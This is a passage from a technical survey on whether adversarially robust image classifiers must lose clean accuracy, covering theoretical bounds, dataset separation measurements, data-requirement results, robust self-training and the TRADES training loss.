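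Preetum Nakkiran's objection matters more for whether the loss is unavoidable. A new network could not learn to classify real pictures from the adversarial examples he constructed, so these examples did not exploit useful features. Ilyas and colleagues agree that their experiments do not rule out other causes of vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) develops the same criticism. It uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in a particular network's weights without directly using predictive features of the data.

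Developers could in principle fix a bug that adversarial examples exploit without losing any clean accuracy, but making a network ignore a useful feature removes real evidence. The more adversarial examples exploit useful features rather than bugs, the more of the vulnerability comes from a true conflict between robustness and accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues have some evidence that useful features play a large role. They trained five types of network on the altered pictures and found that the types that learned most from them were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for a different network. Bugs specific to one set of weights would not produce that pattern.

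Even so, the experiments show only that fragile features are sufficient for fairly good accuracy, not that they are necessary for the best accuracy. A dog's fragile features may mostly repeat information that its ears and muzzle already provide. The 63.3% figure measures how much a network can learn from fragile features alone, so it is weak evidence of how much accuracy a network would lose if it used every robust feature and no fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues themselves describe a simple problem where ordinary training produces a fragile classifier, even though a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust one exists and robust training finds it.

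### A lower limit on robust error

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) quantifies the conflict without reference to features, starting from pairs of pictures. If a cat and a horse are within $2\epsilon$ of each other, the attacker can move both to the point halfway between them. Any label a classifier gives that point will be wrong for one of the two.

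To find the lowest possible error, one pairs off as many cats and horses as possible, using each picture once and only allowing pairs within $2\epsilon$. With equally common classes, if $m$ is the largest share of each class that can be paired, then

$$\text{lowest possible robust error} = \frac{m}{2}.$$

If 40% of the cats can be paired with 40% of the horses, no classifier can have a robust error below 20%. Bhagoji and colleagues proved that some classifier achieves this minimum. The general version of the result uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost, and applies to any two distributions under mild technical conditions.

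They calculated the minimum unavoidable error for two classes from each of three datasets, using 2,000 training pictures per class. In CIFAR-10 the classes were cats and horses, and the minimum stayed at zero until the attacker could change each colour value by about 0.2 on a 0-to-1 scale. Tests on CIFAR-10 usually allow changes of up to 8/255, or about 0.03. Robust classifiers lose several points of clean accuracy at that setting, yet the calculated unavoidable error there is zero.

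When the attacker's changes to an image were limited by Euclidean distance, the calculation gave a minimum error rate above zero once the attacker was strong enough. But adversarially trained networks made more errors than this minimum, and the gap widened as the attacker became stronger, especially on CIFAR-10. The minimum therefore did not account for most of these networks' error.

A limit of zero means only that some classifier could handle those 4,000 pictures, and one that had memorised them would meet that standard. Among all possible photographs of cats and horses there may be closer pairs than in a sample of this size, and ten classes offer more chances of such a pair than two. The next section examines the distances between real image classes, which matter even more to the argument that robustness could come without any loss of accuracy.

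The bound also concerns robust error, while the dispute is about clean accuracy. A classifier might be unable to avoid some errors under attack and still classify every unaltered image correctly. To establish a loss of clean accuracy, researchers must show that the best classifier under attack differs from the best classifier on unaltered images.

### Exact answers for Gaussian data

That comparison is possible when each class is a Gaussian cloud, meaning points scattered around a centre following a bell curve in every direction. Bhagoji and colleagues analysed two equally common clouds and an attacker who can change each feature by up to $\epsilon$. If the features are independent and have equal spread, the attacker can erase any feature whose mean is no greater than $\epsilon$, so the best robust classifier ignores it.

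This happened to the weak features above, but the accuracy loss can be much smaller. Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and 100 others have means of 0.1, all with a standard deviation of 1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The best classifier for clean inputs has 98.7% clean accuracy and 87.8% robust accuracy. The best robust classifier uses only the strong feature, which lowers clean accuracy by one percentage point to 97.7% and raises robust accuracy to 96.4%.

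The loss can also be zero when the attacker's measure of distance matches how the data are spread out, because the same classifier is then best at every level of attack. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training* (2021) reports a related result for an attacker who alters the whole distribution of inputs. In its Gaussian classification model, the trade-off depends on how one measures the alterations and disappears for Euclidean distance.

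Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, found another source of conflict, which appears even with Euclidean distance. It arises when one class is more common than the other. Let the two clouds have centres $\mu$ and $-\mu$ and a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and let $\pi$ be the share of inputs in the first class. The best classifier for clean inputs is

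$$\text{sign}\big(x^\top \mu - q/2\big), \qquad q = \ln\frac{1-\pi}{\pi}.$$

For an attacker with a limit of $\epsilon$, smaller than the length of $\mu$, the best classifier is

$$\text{sign}\big(x^\top \mu\,(1-\epsilon/\lVert\mu\rVert) - q/2\big).$$

If the classes are equally common, $q$ is zero and the two rules are identical, so there is no trade-off. If one class is rarer, the robust classifier moves the boundary towards it. The attacker can push inputs across the boundary from both sides, but more of them come from the common class, so giving that class more room reduces the total error under attack.

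Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with a rare class that makes up 20% of inputs, centres at a distance of 1 from the origin and $\epsilon = 0.5$. Their formulas give these results:

| | Best classifier for clean inputs | Best robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Clean errors on the rare class | 38% | 65% |
| Clean errors on the common class | 4.5% | 0.9% |

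Overall clean accuracy falls by only 2.5 points, but the loss is entirely on the rare class, while accuracy on the common class improves. With three classes, the effect can be more extreme. In one example, the best robust classifier never predicts the middle class, although 30% of inputs belong to it.

As with the theorem about weak features, no amount of data or computing power would remove this loss, and a deep network could do no better than these simple rules. But this result is unlikely to explain the losses on CIFAR-10, because all ten classes are equally common. The formulas also can't be used to calculate the loss for photographs, because photographs of cats and horses do not form two round Gaussian clouds.

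The trade-off is harder to calculate when data is limited, even in the Gaussian case. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated the exact trade-off for predicting a number rather than a label, including how it changes with the amount of data. For classification, *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training* (2020) gives exact results for common training methods but does not determine the best possible trade-off for a given amount of data per feature.

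### From constructed problems to photographs

All these proofs of a trade-off start from a fully specified data distribution. Nobody can specify the distribution of photographs, so nobody knows how accurate a classifier could be if it used all the robust evidence in them and nothing else. In the 901-feature problem that accuracy is $p$, and the theorem can't be applied without it.

In the closest test of the theory on real pictures, Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens, treating each pixel as a feature. The ordinary classifier gave some weight even to pixels barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation, as the theory predicts. On the training pictures, adversarial training reduced clean accuracy from 98.4% to 94.1% and raised robust accuracy from 13.7% to 76.1%.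 (The published figures for test pictures must contain an error, because they show the adversarially trained classifier with higher robust accuracy than clean accuracy.) They then trained an ordinary classifier on only the most strongly correlated pixels. With few enough pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained classifier, and adding more weakly correlated pixels made it more accurate and less robust.

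This shows that the proposed mechanism occurs in real data, but only for linear classifiers, which weigh each pixel separately. A deep network can combine pixels into robust features, such as the shape of a stroke.

Robust deep networks also differ from the robust classifier in the theorem, which is equally accurate with and without an attack. The accuracy of the most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench falls from 93.6% to 75.28% under attack, so it still depends heavily on features that an attacker can change, not just on a small set of safe ones. Its loss of clean accuracy may partly reflect imperfect training.

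Small alterations to a photograph do not fool people, but Tsipras and colleagues argue that this does not prove a classifier can be both accurate and robust. They say people are less accurate than the best classifiers on some benchmarks, possibly because people do not use fragile features. They add that even if a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists for a dataset, current networks may still get much of their accuracy from fragile features. Robust training would then reduce their clean accuracy, but a better network could avoid this loss.

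## When could robustness cost no accuracy?

A classifier could be robust without losing accuracy if the attacker can never make pictures of two different classes look alike. The standard image datasets seem to meet this condition, which suggests that much of the measured loss comes from limited data and imperfect training. But such a classifier may be impossible to find with a realistic amount of data, and robust classifiers on the main CIFAR-10 benchmark are still less accurate than ordinary ones. The usual limits on alterations may also contribute to the loss, because some permitted alterations change what a person sees in the picture.

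### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the loss is not inherent. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs with different labels are at least $2r$ apart:

$$\text{dist}\big(\mathcal{X}^{(i)}, \mathcal{X}^{(j)}\big) \geq 2r \quad \text{for all } i \neq j.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ is the set of inputs with label $i$. They measured the distance between pictures as the largest difference in any single colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the attacker's limit $\epsilon$ is smaller than $r$, the attacker cannot move two pictures with different labels to the same point.

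They measured the smallest distances in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and the restricted version of ImageNet:

| Dataset | Attacker's usual limit | Separation needed | Closest training pictures with different labels | Closest test and training pictures with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
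| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All four datasets pass, although Yang and colleagues had to remove a few bad images. They removed three of the 73,257 images in SVHN, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

### Why separation guarantees a good classifier

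If the classes are r-separated, a simple rule is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It assigns each input to the class that contains the member nearest to that input.

Suppose that all possible CIFAR-10 pictures of different classes were at least as far apart as those in the training set. An unaltered cat picture is at distance 0 from the set of cats and at least 0.212 from every other class. After the attacker changes each colour value by up to 0.031, the picture is at most 0.031 from the cats and at least 0.181 from every other class, so the rule labels it correctly. The same reasoning works for any alteration smaller than $r$.

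To apply the rule, a developer would need every possible picture in each class, but has only a sample. A new picture of a cat may well be closer to some picture of a dog in the training set than to any of the cat pictures there. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not establish perfect accuracy on the whole distribution, but they still conclude that the trade-off is "not intrinsic".

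That conclusion is too strong, because large distances within a dataset are weak evidence that the underlying classes do not overlap. Tsipras and colleagues constructed a problem where a loss of accuracy is unavoidable. Yang and colleagues point out that this problem is not r-separated, because its bell curves overlap and its strong feature is sometimes wrong. But a sample from it would look separated. In 50,000 draws from the 901-feature example with a limit of 0.2, the closest two inputs with different labels would almost certainly be more than 3 apart, and separation requires only 0.4. This is because any two inputs with hundreds of independent features are likely to differ a lot in at least one.

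A better argument is based on human vision. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, note that researchers usually choose alterations that people cannot notice. People are therefore both accurate and robust, which suggests that a trained classifier could match them. As Tsipras and colleagues argued, a classifier that matches people may still be less accurate than the best ordinary classifiers.

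### Robust networks do badly on new pictures

Even if a better classifier exists, developers may not find it because what a network learns from adversarial training carries over poorly to new pictures. Yang and colleagues compared networks' accuracy on training and test pictures from CIFAR-10. An ordinary network labelled every training picture and 93.8% of the test pictures correctly. An adversarially trained network labelled 99.8% of the training pictures correctly but only 83.5% of the test pictures. Under attack, its accuracy was about 93% on training pictures and 43.5% on test pictures. The network therefore had enough capacity to be both accurate and robust on the 50,000 training pictures.

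Dropout is a common remedy for this kind of failure. It switches off a random share of the network's units at each training step, so the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Yang and colleagues added dropout to adversarial training, to TRADES (which the next section explains) and to a version of robust self-training that used only labelled pictures. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy without dropout, then with it.

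| Training method | SVHN, clean | SVHN, robust | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.85% → 96.66% | 2.66% → 1.52% | 93.81% → 93.87% | 0% → 0% |
| Adversarial training | 91.68% → 93.05% | 54.17% → 57.90% | 83.51% → 85.20% | 43.51% → 43.07% |
| Robust self-training | 92.39% → 95.19% | 51.39% → 55.22% | 83.87% → 85.49% | 41.75% → 40.24% |
| TRADES | 91.85% → 94.10% | 54.37% → 62.41% | 85.55% → 86.43% | 46.63% → 49.01% |

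On SVHN, robust self-training with dropout came within 1.5 points of the ordinary network's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the closest method was 7.4 points behind, and dropout slightly reduced robust accuracy for two of the three methods. Robust accuracy was measured with a ten-step PGD attack, so AutoAttack would probably give lower figures.

These results show that part of the accuracy loss comes from the training method, since a standard technique reduced it without new data. Most of the loss on CIFAR-10 remained.

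### Robustness can require more data

Another explanation is that 50,000 images are too few. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two equally common Gaussian clouds with opposite centres. The learner must find the direction from one centre to the other.

Suppose two classes, labelled +1 and −1, share 10,000 features. In one class, each feature has a mean of either +1 or −1. The other class has the opposite means, and every feature has a standard deviation of 5. A learner with one labelled example can use it as a set of weights, reversing its signs if the label is −1, and then label new inputs by the sign of their weighted sum. This gives over 99.9% clean accuracy, but if an attacker can change each feature by 0.5, robust accuracy is almost zero. If the learner averages ten such examples instead, robust accuracy rises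 above 99%.

The difference comes from noise in the weights. Each weight is the true mean plus an error, and with one example the typical error is about five times as large as the mean. On clean inputs, these errors mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can prevent this by pushing every feature in the most damaging direction. Averaging more examples makes the errors smaller, which weakens the attack.

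Schmidt and colleagues proved a general version of this. They set the noise so that one example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. With $d$ features and a small constant limit $\epsilon$, the number of examples $n$ needed for robustness satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \;\leq\; n \;\leq\; C\,\epsilon^2\sqrt{d},$$

where $c$ and $C$ are constants. Below the lower limit, no learning algorithm can expect a robust accuracy much above 50%. A problem with 100 times as many features therefore needs roughly ten times as many examples for robustness, while one example remains enough for clean accuracy.

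The amount of extra data needed for robustness depends on the distribution. If every feature is exactly +1 or −1, a learner can undo a small attack by rounding each altered feature to the nearer of the two values, so one example is again enough. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or nearly white. On SVHN, they found that as they added training data, clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did.

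This helps explain why robust accuracy is low, but not why clean accuracy falls. In the 10,000-feature example, the robust classifier trained on ten examples is also more accurate on clean inputs than the one trained on a single example.

### How correct examples can increase clean error

Raghunathan and colleagues offer an explanation for the fall in accuracy. They showed that adversarial training on correctly labelled altered images can increase error on unaltered ones, even when some classifier would make no errors on either.

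Their simplest example involves predicting a number from three features. The true weights are 1, 0 and 2, and the only training example has features (0, 0, 1) and a target of 2. Many sets of weights fit this data point. The learner picks the set with the smallest weights, which is 0, 0 and 2, so only the first weight is wrong.

Now add a second correct example, with features (1, 1, 0) and a target of 1. The smallest weights that fit both examples are ½, ½ and 2. The first weight has improved, but the second, which was right, is now wrong. If the second feature usually takes much larger values than the first, the predictions get worse. For instance, if the average squared value is 10 for the second feature and 1 for the first, and the features are uncorrelated, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.75.

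The accuracy loss disappears once the examples determine all three weights. In this account, the loss comes from too little data and a bias toward small weights that does not suit the problem. Raghunathan and colleagues proved these results for linear prediction, so the results only suggest what might happen in a deep network.

Some evidence from real networks supports this possibility. Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy by less as they added labelled pictures. Tsipras and colleagues found a loss only when data was plentiful. These findings seem to conflict, but they could both be right. Raghunathan and colleagues discuss a theoretical model by Min and others (2020) in which the loss caused by a weak attacker grows with more data and then disappears, while the loss caused by a strong attacker never disappears. A trend over at most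 50,000 pictures is not enough to establish which case applies to photographs.

### Robust self-training

Raghunathan and colleagues studied a remedy called robust self-training, which other researchers had proposed as a way to improve robust accuracy:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled pictures.
2. Use it to label a large collection of unlabelled pictures.
3. Train a robust classifier on both sets.

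The ordinary classifier's labels are mostly right, and they keep the robust classifier close to the ordinary one on typical pictures. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that a version of this method removes the trade-off for linear problems with noiseless targets and unlimited unlabelled data. Its clean error is no higher than the ordinary learner's, and attacks do not increase its error.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled pictures. All the networks below were WideResNet-28-10s, and the attacker had the usual limit of 8/255.

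| Training method | Unlabelled pictures | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with adversarial training | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

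Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points without the unlabelled pictures. When both networks had the pictures, the robust network's clean accuracy was 4.6 points below the ordinary network's. The method removed about two fifths of the loss while raising robust accuracy by almost 13 points. This is strong evidence that a shortage of data causes a substantial part of the loss on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show whether more data would remove the rest.

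### When nobody can find the robust classifier

The amount of data needed could be far beyond what anyone will ever have. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved a result that they call "No Free Robustness". For any number of training examples, they constructed a family of problems with these properties:

- Every problem has a classifier with 100% robust accuracy.
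- A simple learning method always finds a classifier with 100% clean accuracy.
- Every learning method has an average robust accuracy below 51% across the family.

With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random. A table assigns each of their $2^{22}$ combinations (about 4.2 million) a label chosen by coin flip. The last feature is a tiny number with the same sign as the label.

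Anyone who had the table could classify every input perfectly, because small alterations to the first 22 features are easy to round away. An ordinary learner doesn't need the table, since the sign of the last feature gives the label. But an attacker can set that feature to zero, and then the learner has to know the right entry in the table. It has seen at most 50,000 entries, or 1.2%, and can only guess the others. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most

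$$1.2\% + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 98.8\% = 50.6\%.$$

Each additional feature doubles the size of the table, so the amount of data needed grows exponentially.

These problems are r-separated because two inputs with different labels must differ in at least one of the first 22 features, which puts them at least 2 apart. The existence proof by Yang and colleagues therefore applies, but no learning method can be expected to find the classifier it describes. A learner that stops using the last feature also has to guess on clean inputs, so its clean accuracy falls from 100% to about 50%. For a developer with a fixed dataset, this loss matters as much as one that more data could not remove.

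Prach and Lampert found some similarity between photographs and a table of coin flips, although photographs are surely easier because pictures of cats have a lot in common. They split CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 components, ordered by how much the pictures vary along each one. Removing the first 512 left only about 2% of the variation, but an ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% accuracy. CIFAR-10 therefore contains useful evidence that is faint enough for an attacker to overwrite, like the last feature in the construction.

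They also trained networks designed to guarantee that small alterations to a picture cannot change certain labels. Each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set raised the share of test pictures with a correct, guaranteed label by about 5%. More computing power helped much less. The networks could fit the training pictures robustly, so capacity was not the main obstacle at this scale.

### Data with a simple underlying structure

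A classifier is more likely to be robust without losing accuracy if pictures depend on a small number of hidden quantities. By one estimate, the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 picture vary in only about 35 independent ways, and the 784 pixel values of an MNIST picture vary in about 14. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (Javanmard and Mehrabi, 2022) cites these figures and analyses problems where a few hidden quantities determine both the label and a much longer list of features.

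Suppose that 10,000 pixels all carry the same hidden number, and an attacker can change the image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.5. A classifier can recover the number by averaging the pixels, and the attacker can shift that average by at most $0.5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.005$. Javanmard and Mehrabi proved that, if the hidden quantities affect the features strongly enough as the number of features grows, the most accurate classifier for clean inputs also becomes the most robust one in the limit.

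This shows that having many features does not always cause a loss of accuracy. But the most accurate classifiers for CIFAR-10 have almost no robustness, so either photographs do not fit the model or ordinary training does not find the classifier that the theory describes. The second explanation is possible even for data that fit the model, because Javanmard and Mehrabi also constructed a classifier for such data whose error under attack stays well above its clean error.

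### Alterations that change the correct label

All of this assumes that the permitted alterations don't change the correct label. If an alteration does change it, a classifier that keeps its original answer counts as robust by the usual definition but gives the wrong answer.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tested whether altering MNIST digits within a fixed limit could change how people label them. They altered each digit using the most similar digit of another class, then asked people to label the results. When each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, people agreed on a new label for 21% of the altered digits. At a limit of 0.4, the figure was 37%, or 88% when the researchers made the alterations by hand.

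They tested the same pictures on a network with a mathematical guarantee of 87% robust accuracy at the 0.4 limit. Its labels matched the human labels on only 60% of the automatically altered digits and 12% of the hand-altered ones, because the guarantee, though valid, was for the wrong labels.

This exposes another weakness in the argument from distances. MNIST training digits with different labels are at least 0.737 apart, so the dataset still counts as separated at a limit of 0.3. But people gave a new label to about a fifth of the digits altered within that limit. A picture can be far from every picture of another class in the dataset and still be close to a picture of another class that the dataset doesn't include.

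Choosing a better limit does not fully solve the problem, because whether an alteration matters to people does not depend only on its size. A large change in brightness may leave a digit recognisable, while a small stroke can turn a 3 into a 5. Tramèr and colleagues proved that building a distance measure that always agrees with human judgement is as hard as solving the classification problem.

Their limits for MNIST were much larger than the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, but Bartoldson and colleagues found similar cases at 8/255 too. AutoAttack defeated their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three people and GPT-4 labelled the altered versions of these pictures. The people later labelled the originals as well, and on average they were 25% less accurate on the altered versions.

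The researchers classified 727 of the 2,629 altered pictures as invalid. They counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the correct label, or if one rater chose it with high confidence. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the raters made the same mistake as the network. One altered picture of a horse, for example, no longer looked like a horse to them.

Assuming people would have labelled the other 7,371 altered pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises their accuracy to 96.46% and the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The limits on alterations therefore account for only a minority of the network's failures under attack. The study is small, and all three participants belonged to the research team.

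These results concern accuracy under attack. Clean accuracy could also suffer if training includes such alterations, because the network would have to learn to call a picture "horse" when it now looks like something else. Bartoldson and colleagues have preliminary evidence that attacks during training can produce invalid pictures, but that evidence does not show how much clean accuracy is lost as a result.

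Robustness to a different set of perturbations can come with no loss of clean accuracy. Raghunathan and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. The ordinary network had 94.6% clean accuracy and 0.2% robust accuracy. Training on the most damaging of ten combinations of rotation and shift raised these to 95.0% and 73.9%, and adding robust self-training raised them to 95.8% and 75.1%. Both figures rose perhaps because learning to recognise a tilted truck also helps with ordinary pictures of trucks.

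### A recent attempt to reconcile the two goals

Researchers are still looking for training methods that make classifiers robust to small changes in colour values without losing accuracy. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) say in *Robust Alignment* that their method, RAAT, reconciles clean accuracy with robustness. It builds on their finding that training pictures contribute little to robustness if the network labels them correctly but a very weak attack could make it get them wrong. Altering these pictures less during training improved clean accuracy and hardly changed robust accuracy.

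RAAT therefore uses weaker alterations for such pictures. It also adds a loss term for blends of two altered versions of a picture. The term encourages the network to give the blend a prediction midway between its predictions for the two unaltered versions, or closer to one of them if the blend is uneven.

On CIFAR-10 with a WideResNet-28-10, RAAT had 87.54% clean accuracy and 51.76% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 87.49% and 50.96% for plain adversarial training. The difference in clean accuracy is smaller than the variation between training runs. With the smaller ResNet-18, RAAT's gains over plain adversarial training were 0.77 points in clean accuracy and 1.20 points in robust accuracy.

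Wang and colleagues compare RAAT mainly with other robust methods. Raghunathan and colleagues trained an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 to 95.2% clean accuracy, almost eight points higher than RAAT's. The comparison is rough because the training setups differ, but RAAT clearly fails to recover most of the clean accuracy lost to robust training. Robust self-training got much closer to ordinary clean accuracy with the same architecture, though it trained on half a million extra images.

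### Causes and remedies

More than one of the following causes could reduce accuracy on the same dataset. Only the first would make the loss unavoidable for a fixed task and attacker.

| Possible cause | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution: robust evidence is too weak to replace the fragile evidence | None through better training or more data | Tsipras and colleagues proved it for a constructed problem. Nobody has proved it for photographs, and the distances measured by Yang and colleagues do not rule it out. |
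| Data: there are too few examples to learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust | More labelled, unlabelled or generated pictures | Schmidt and colleagues and Prach and Lampert proved that robustness can require far more data. With 500,000 unlabelled pictures, Raghunathan and colleagues reduced the loss on CIFAR-10 from 7.9 to 4.6 points. |
| Training method: the method does not make good use of the available data | Dropout, or weaker alterations for some training pictures | Dropout reduced the loss in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, especially on SVHN. RAAT brought only small gains. |
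| Perturbation set: some permitted alterations change the correct label | Leave out invalid pictures, or choose alterations that better match human judgement | Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of 2,629 successful attacks invalid. The effect on clean accuracy is uncertain, but training against rotations and shifts caused no loss. |

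## How does TRADES set the balance between accuracy and robustness?

TRADES is a form of adversarial training whose loss has separate terms for accuracy and robustness. The weight on the robustness term, written $1/\lambda$, sets the balance between them. On CIFAR-10, raising this weight from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. The first increases in the weight produced most of the gain in robustness with little loss of clean accuracy, while each of the last few points of robustness required a larger loss. The weight sets a point on a trade-off curve, but a better method can move the whole curve, so the existence of this setting does not prove that the loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

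### Two ways to fail under attack

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, started from the two ways in which a classifier can fail when someone attacks it. It gets some pictures wrong before the attacker does anything. It gets others right, but they lie so close to the decision boundary that a permitted alteration can push them across. Every failure belongs to exactly one of these groups, so

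$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}.$$

Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy, and natural error is 100% minus clean accuracy. Boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly but that lie within $\epsilon$ of the decision boundary. The most robust CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy. Its natural error of 6.4% and boundary error of 18.32% add up to its robust error of 24.72%.

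The equation holds for every classifier, so it does not imply a conflict between the two kinds of error. Zhang and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional problem to show how a conflict can arise. The inputs are spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into strips of width $\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, there are ten strips. The correct label alternates from strip to strip, starting with negative.

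| | Follows the strips exactly | Always answers "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error | 0% | 50% |
| Boundary error | 100% | 0% |
| Robust error | 100% | 50% |

The first classifier is always right on unaltered inputs, but every input is within 0.1 of a strip with the other label, so an attacker can always change the answer. The second classifier gives the same answer for every input, so it is wrong half the time, but an attacker can't change its answer. A language model that refuses every request is secure in the same way.

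No classifier has a robust error below 50% here. The inputs 0.03 and 0.13 have different labels, and the attacker can move the first onto the second. Whatever label a classifier gives to 0.13, it fails on one of the two, and the whole line divides into pairs like this. Some classifiers are compromises between the two in the table. For example, with very narrow strips, a classifier that follows the labels on the left half of the line and answers "positive" on the right half has a natural error of about 25% and a robust error of about 75%.

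The conflict is this severe because inputs with different labels touch, and the attacker can cross an entire strip. If gaps wider than $2\epsilon$ separated the strips, a classifier could put its boundaries in the middle of the gaps and make no errors of either kind. Raghunathan and colleagues similarly object that this explanation, like the one by Tsipras and colleagues, covers only cases where no accurate classifier fits the altered data.

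### The loss

TRADES trains a network by solving

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L\big(f_\theta(x),\,f_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

As before, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of pictures $x$ with correct labels $y$, and $\Delta$ for the set of permitted alterations $\delta$. The network's output $f_\theta(x)$ is a list of probabilities, one for each label. $L$ is the cross-entropy, which measures how badly one such list matches another, and the correct label is treated as a list that gives that label a probability of 1. The developer chooses $\lambda$, a positive number.

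The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary training loss on the original picture. The second compares the network's output on the original with its output on an altered copy, using the alteration that makes the two outputs differ most. Standard adversarial training instead compares the output on the altered picture with the correct label and has no separate term for the original.

Suppose a network with two labels gives a picture of a cat a 90% probability of "cat", and the worst alteration lowers this to 60%. The loss in ordinary adversarial training is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51. TRADES adds two terms. The first is the loss on the original picture, $-\ln 0.9$, or 0.11. The second compares the output on the altered picture with the output on the original, and is $-(0.9\ln 0.6 + 0.1\ln 0.4)$, or 0.55. The second term is multiplied by a weight, $1/\lambda$, so the total is 0.66 if the weight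 is 1 and 3.41 if it is 6. At the higher weight, almost all of the loss comes from the second term.

The second term rewards consistency even when the answer is wrong. A network that confidently gave every picture the same label would reduce the term almost to zero. This is why, in the problem with the strips, TRADES approaches the "positive" classifier as the term's weight grows and the perfectly accurate one as the weight shrinks. Because the term measures only consistency, developers can also calculate it on unlabelled pictures, as in the version of robust self-training that uses TRADES.

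An older method also compared a network's outputs on two versions of a picture, but it made the second version by adding random noise. When Zhang and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10, the network had 94.64% clean accuracy but only 0.15% robust accuracy. The search for the worst alteration is therefore essential to TRADES.

### The training procedure

For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues trained networks as follows, with colour values on a scale from 0 to 1:

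1. Take a batch of 128 training pictures.
2. Make a copy of each picture and add a tiny amount of random noise to it.
3. Run ten steps of PGD on the copy, with a step size of 0.007 and a limit of 0.031, to increase the difference between the network's outputs on the copy and the original.
4. Calculate both terms of the loss, and adjust the network's parameters to reduce the total.
5. Continue with new batches until the network has gone through the training set 100 times.

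Step 2 needs the noise because an exact copy of the original would produce the same output. The difference between the outputs would then be at its minimum, where the gradient is zero, so the search would have no direction to start in. Zhang and colleagues note that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

### What the theorem guarantees

The loss comes from an upper bound on robust error. A count of errors is hard to minimise directly because it jumps from 0 to 1 as an input crosses the boundary. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a smoother quantity that is never smaller. For two labels, let $f(x)$ be a score whose sign gives the answer, and let $\phi(z) = \max(1-z,\,0)$, a standard choice known as the hinge loss. The theorem then gives

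$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) - R^*_{\text{nat}} \;\leq\; \big[R_\phi(f) - R^*_\phi\big] \;+\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\phi\big(f(X)\,f(X+\delta)/\lambda\big)\Big].$$

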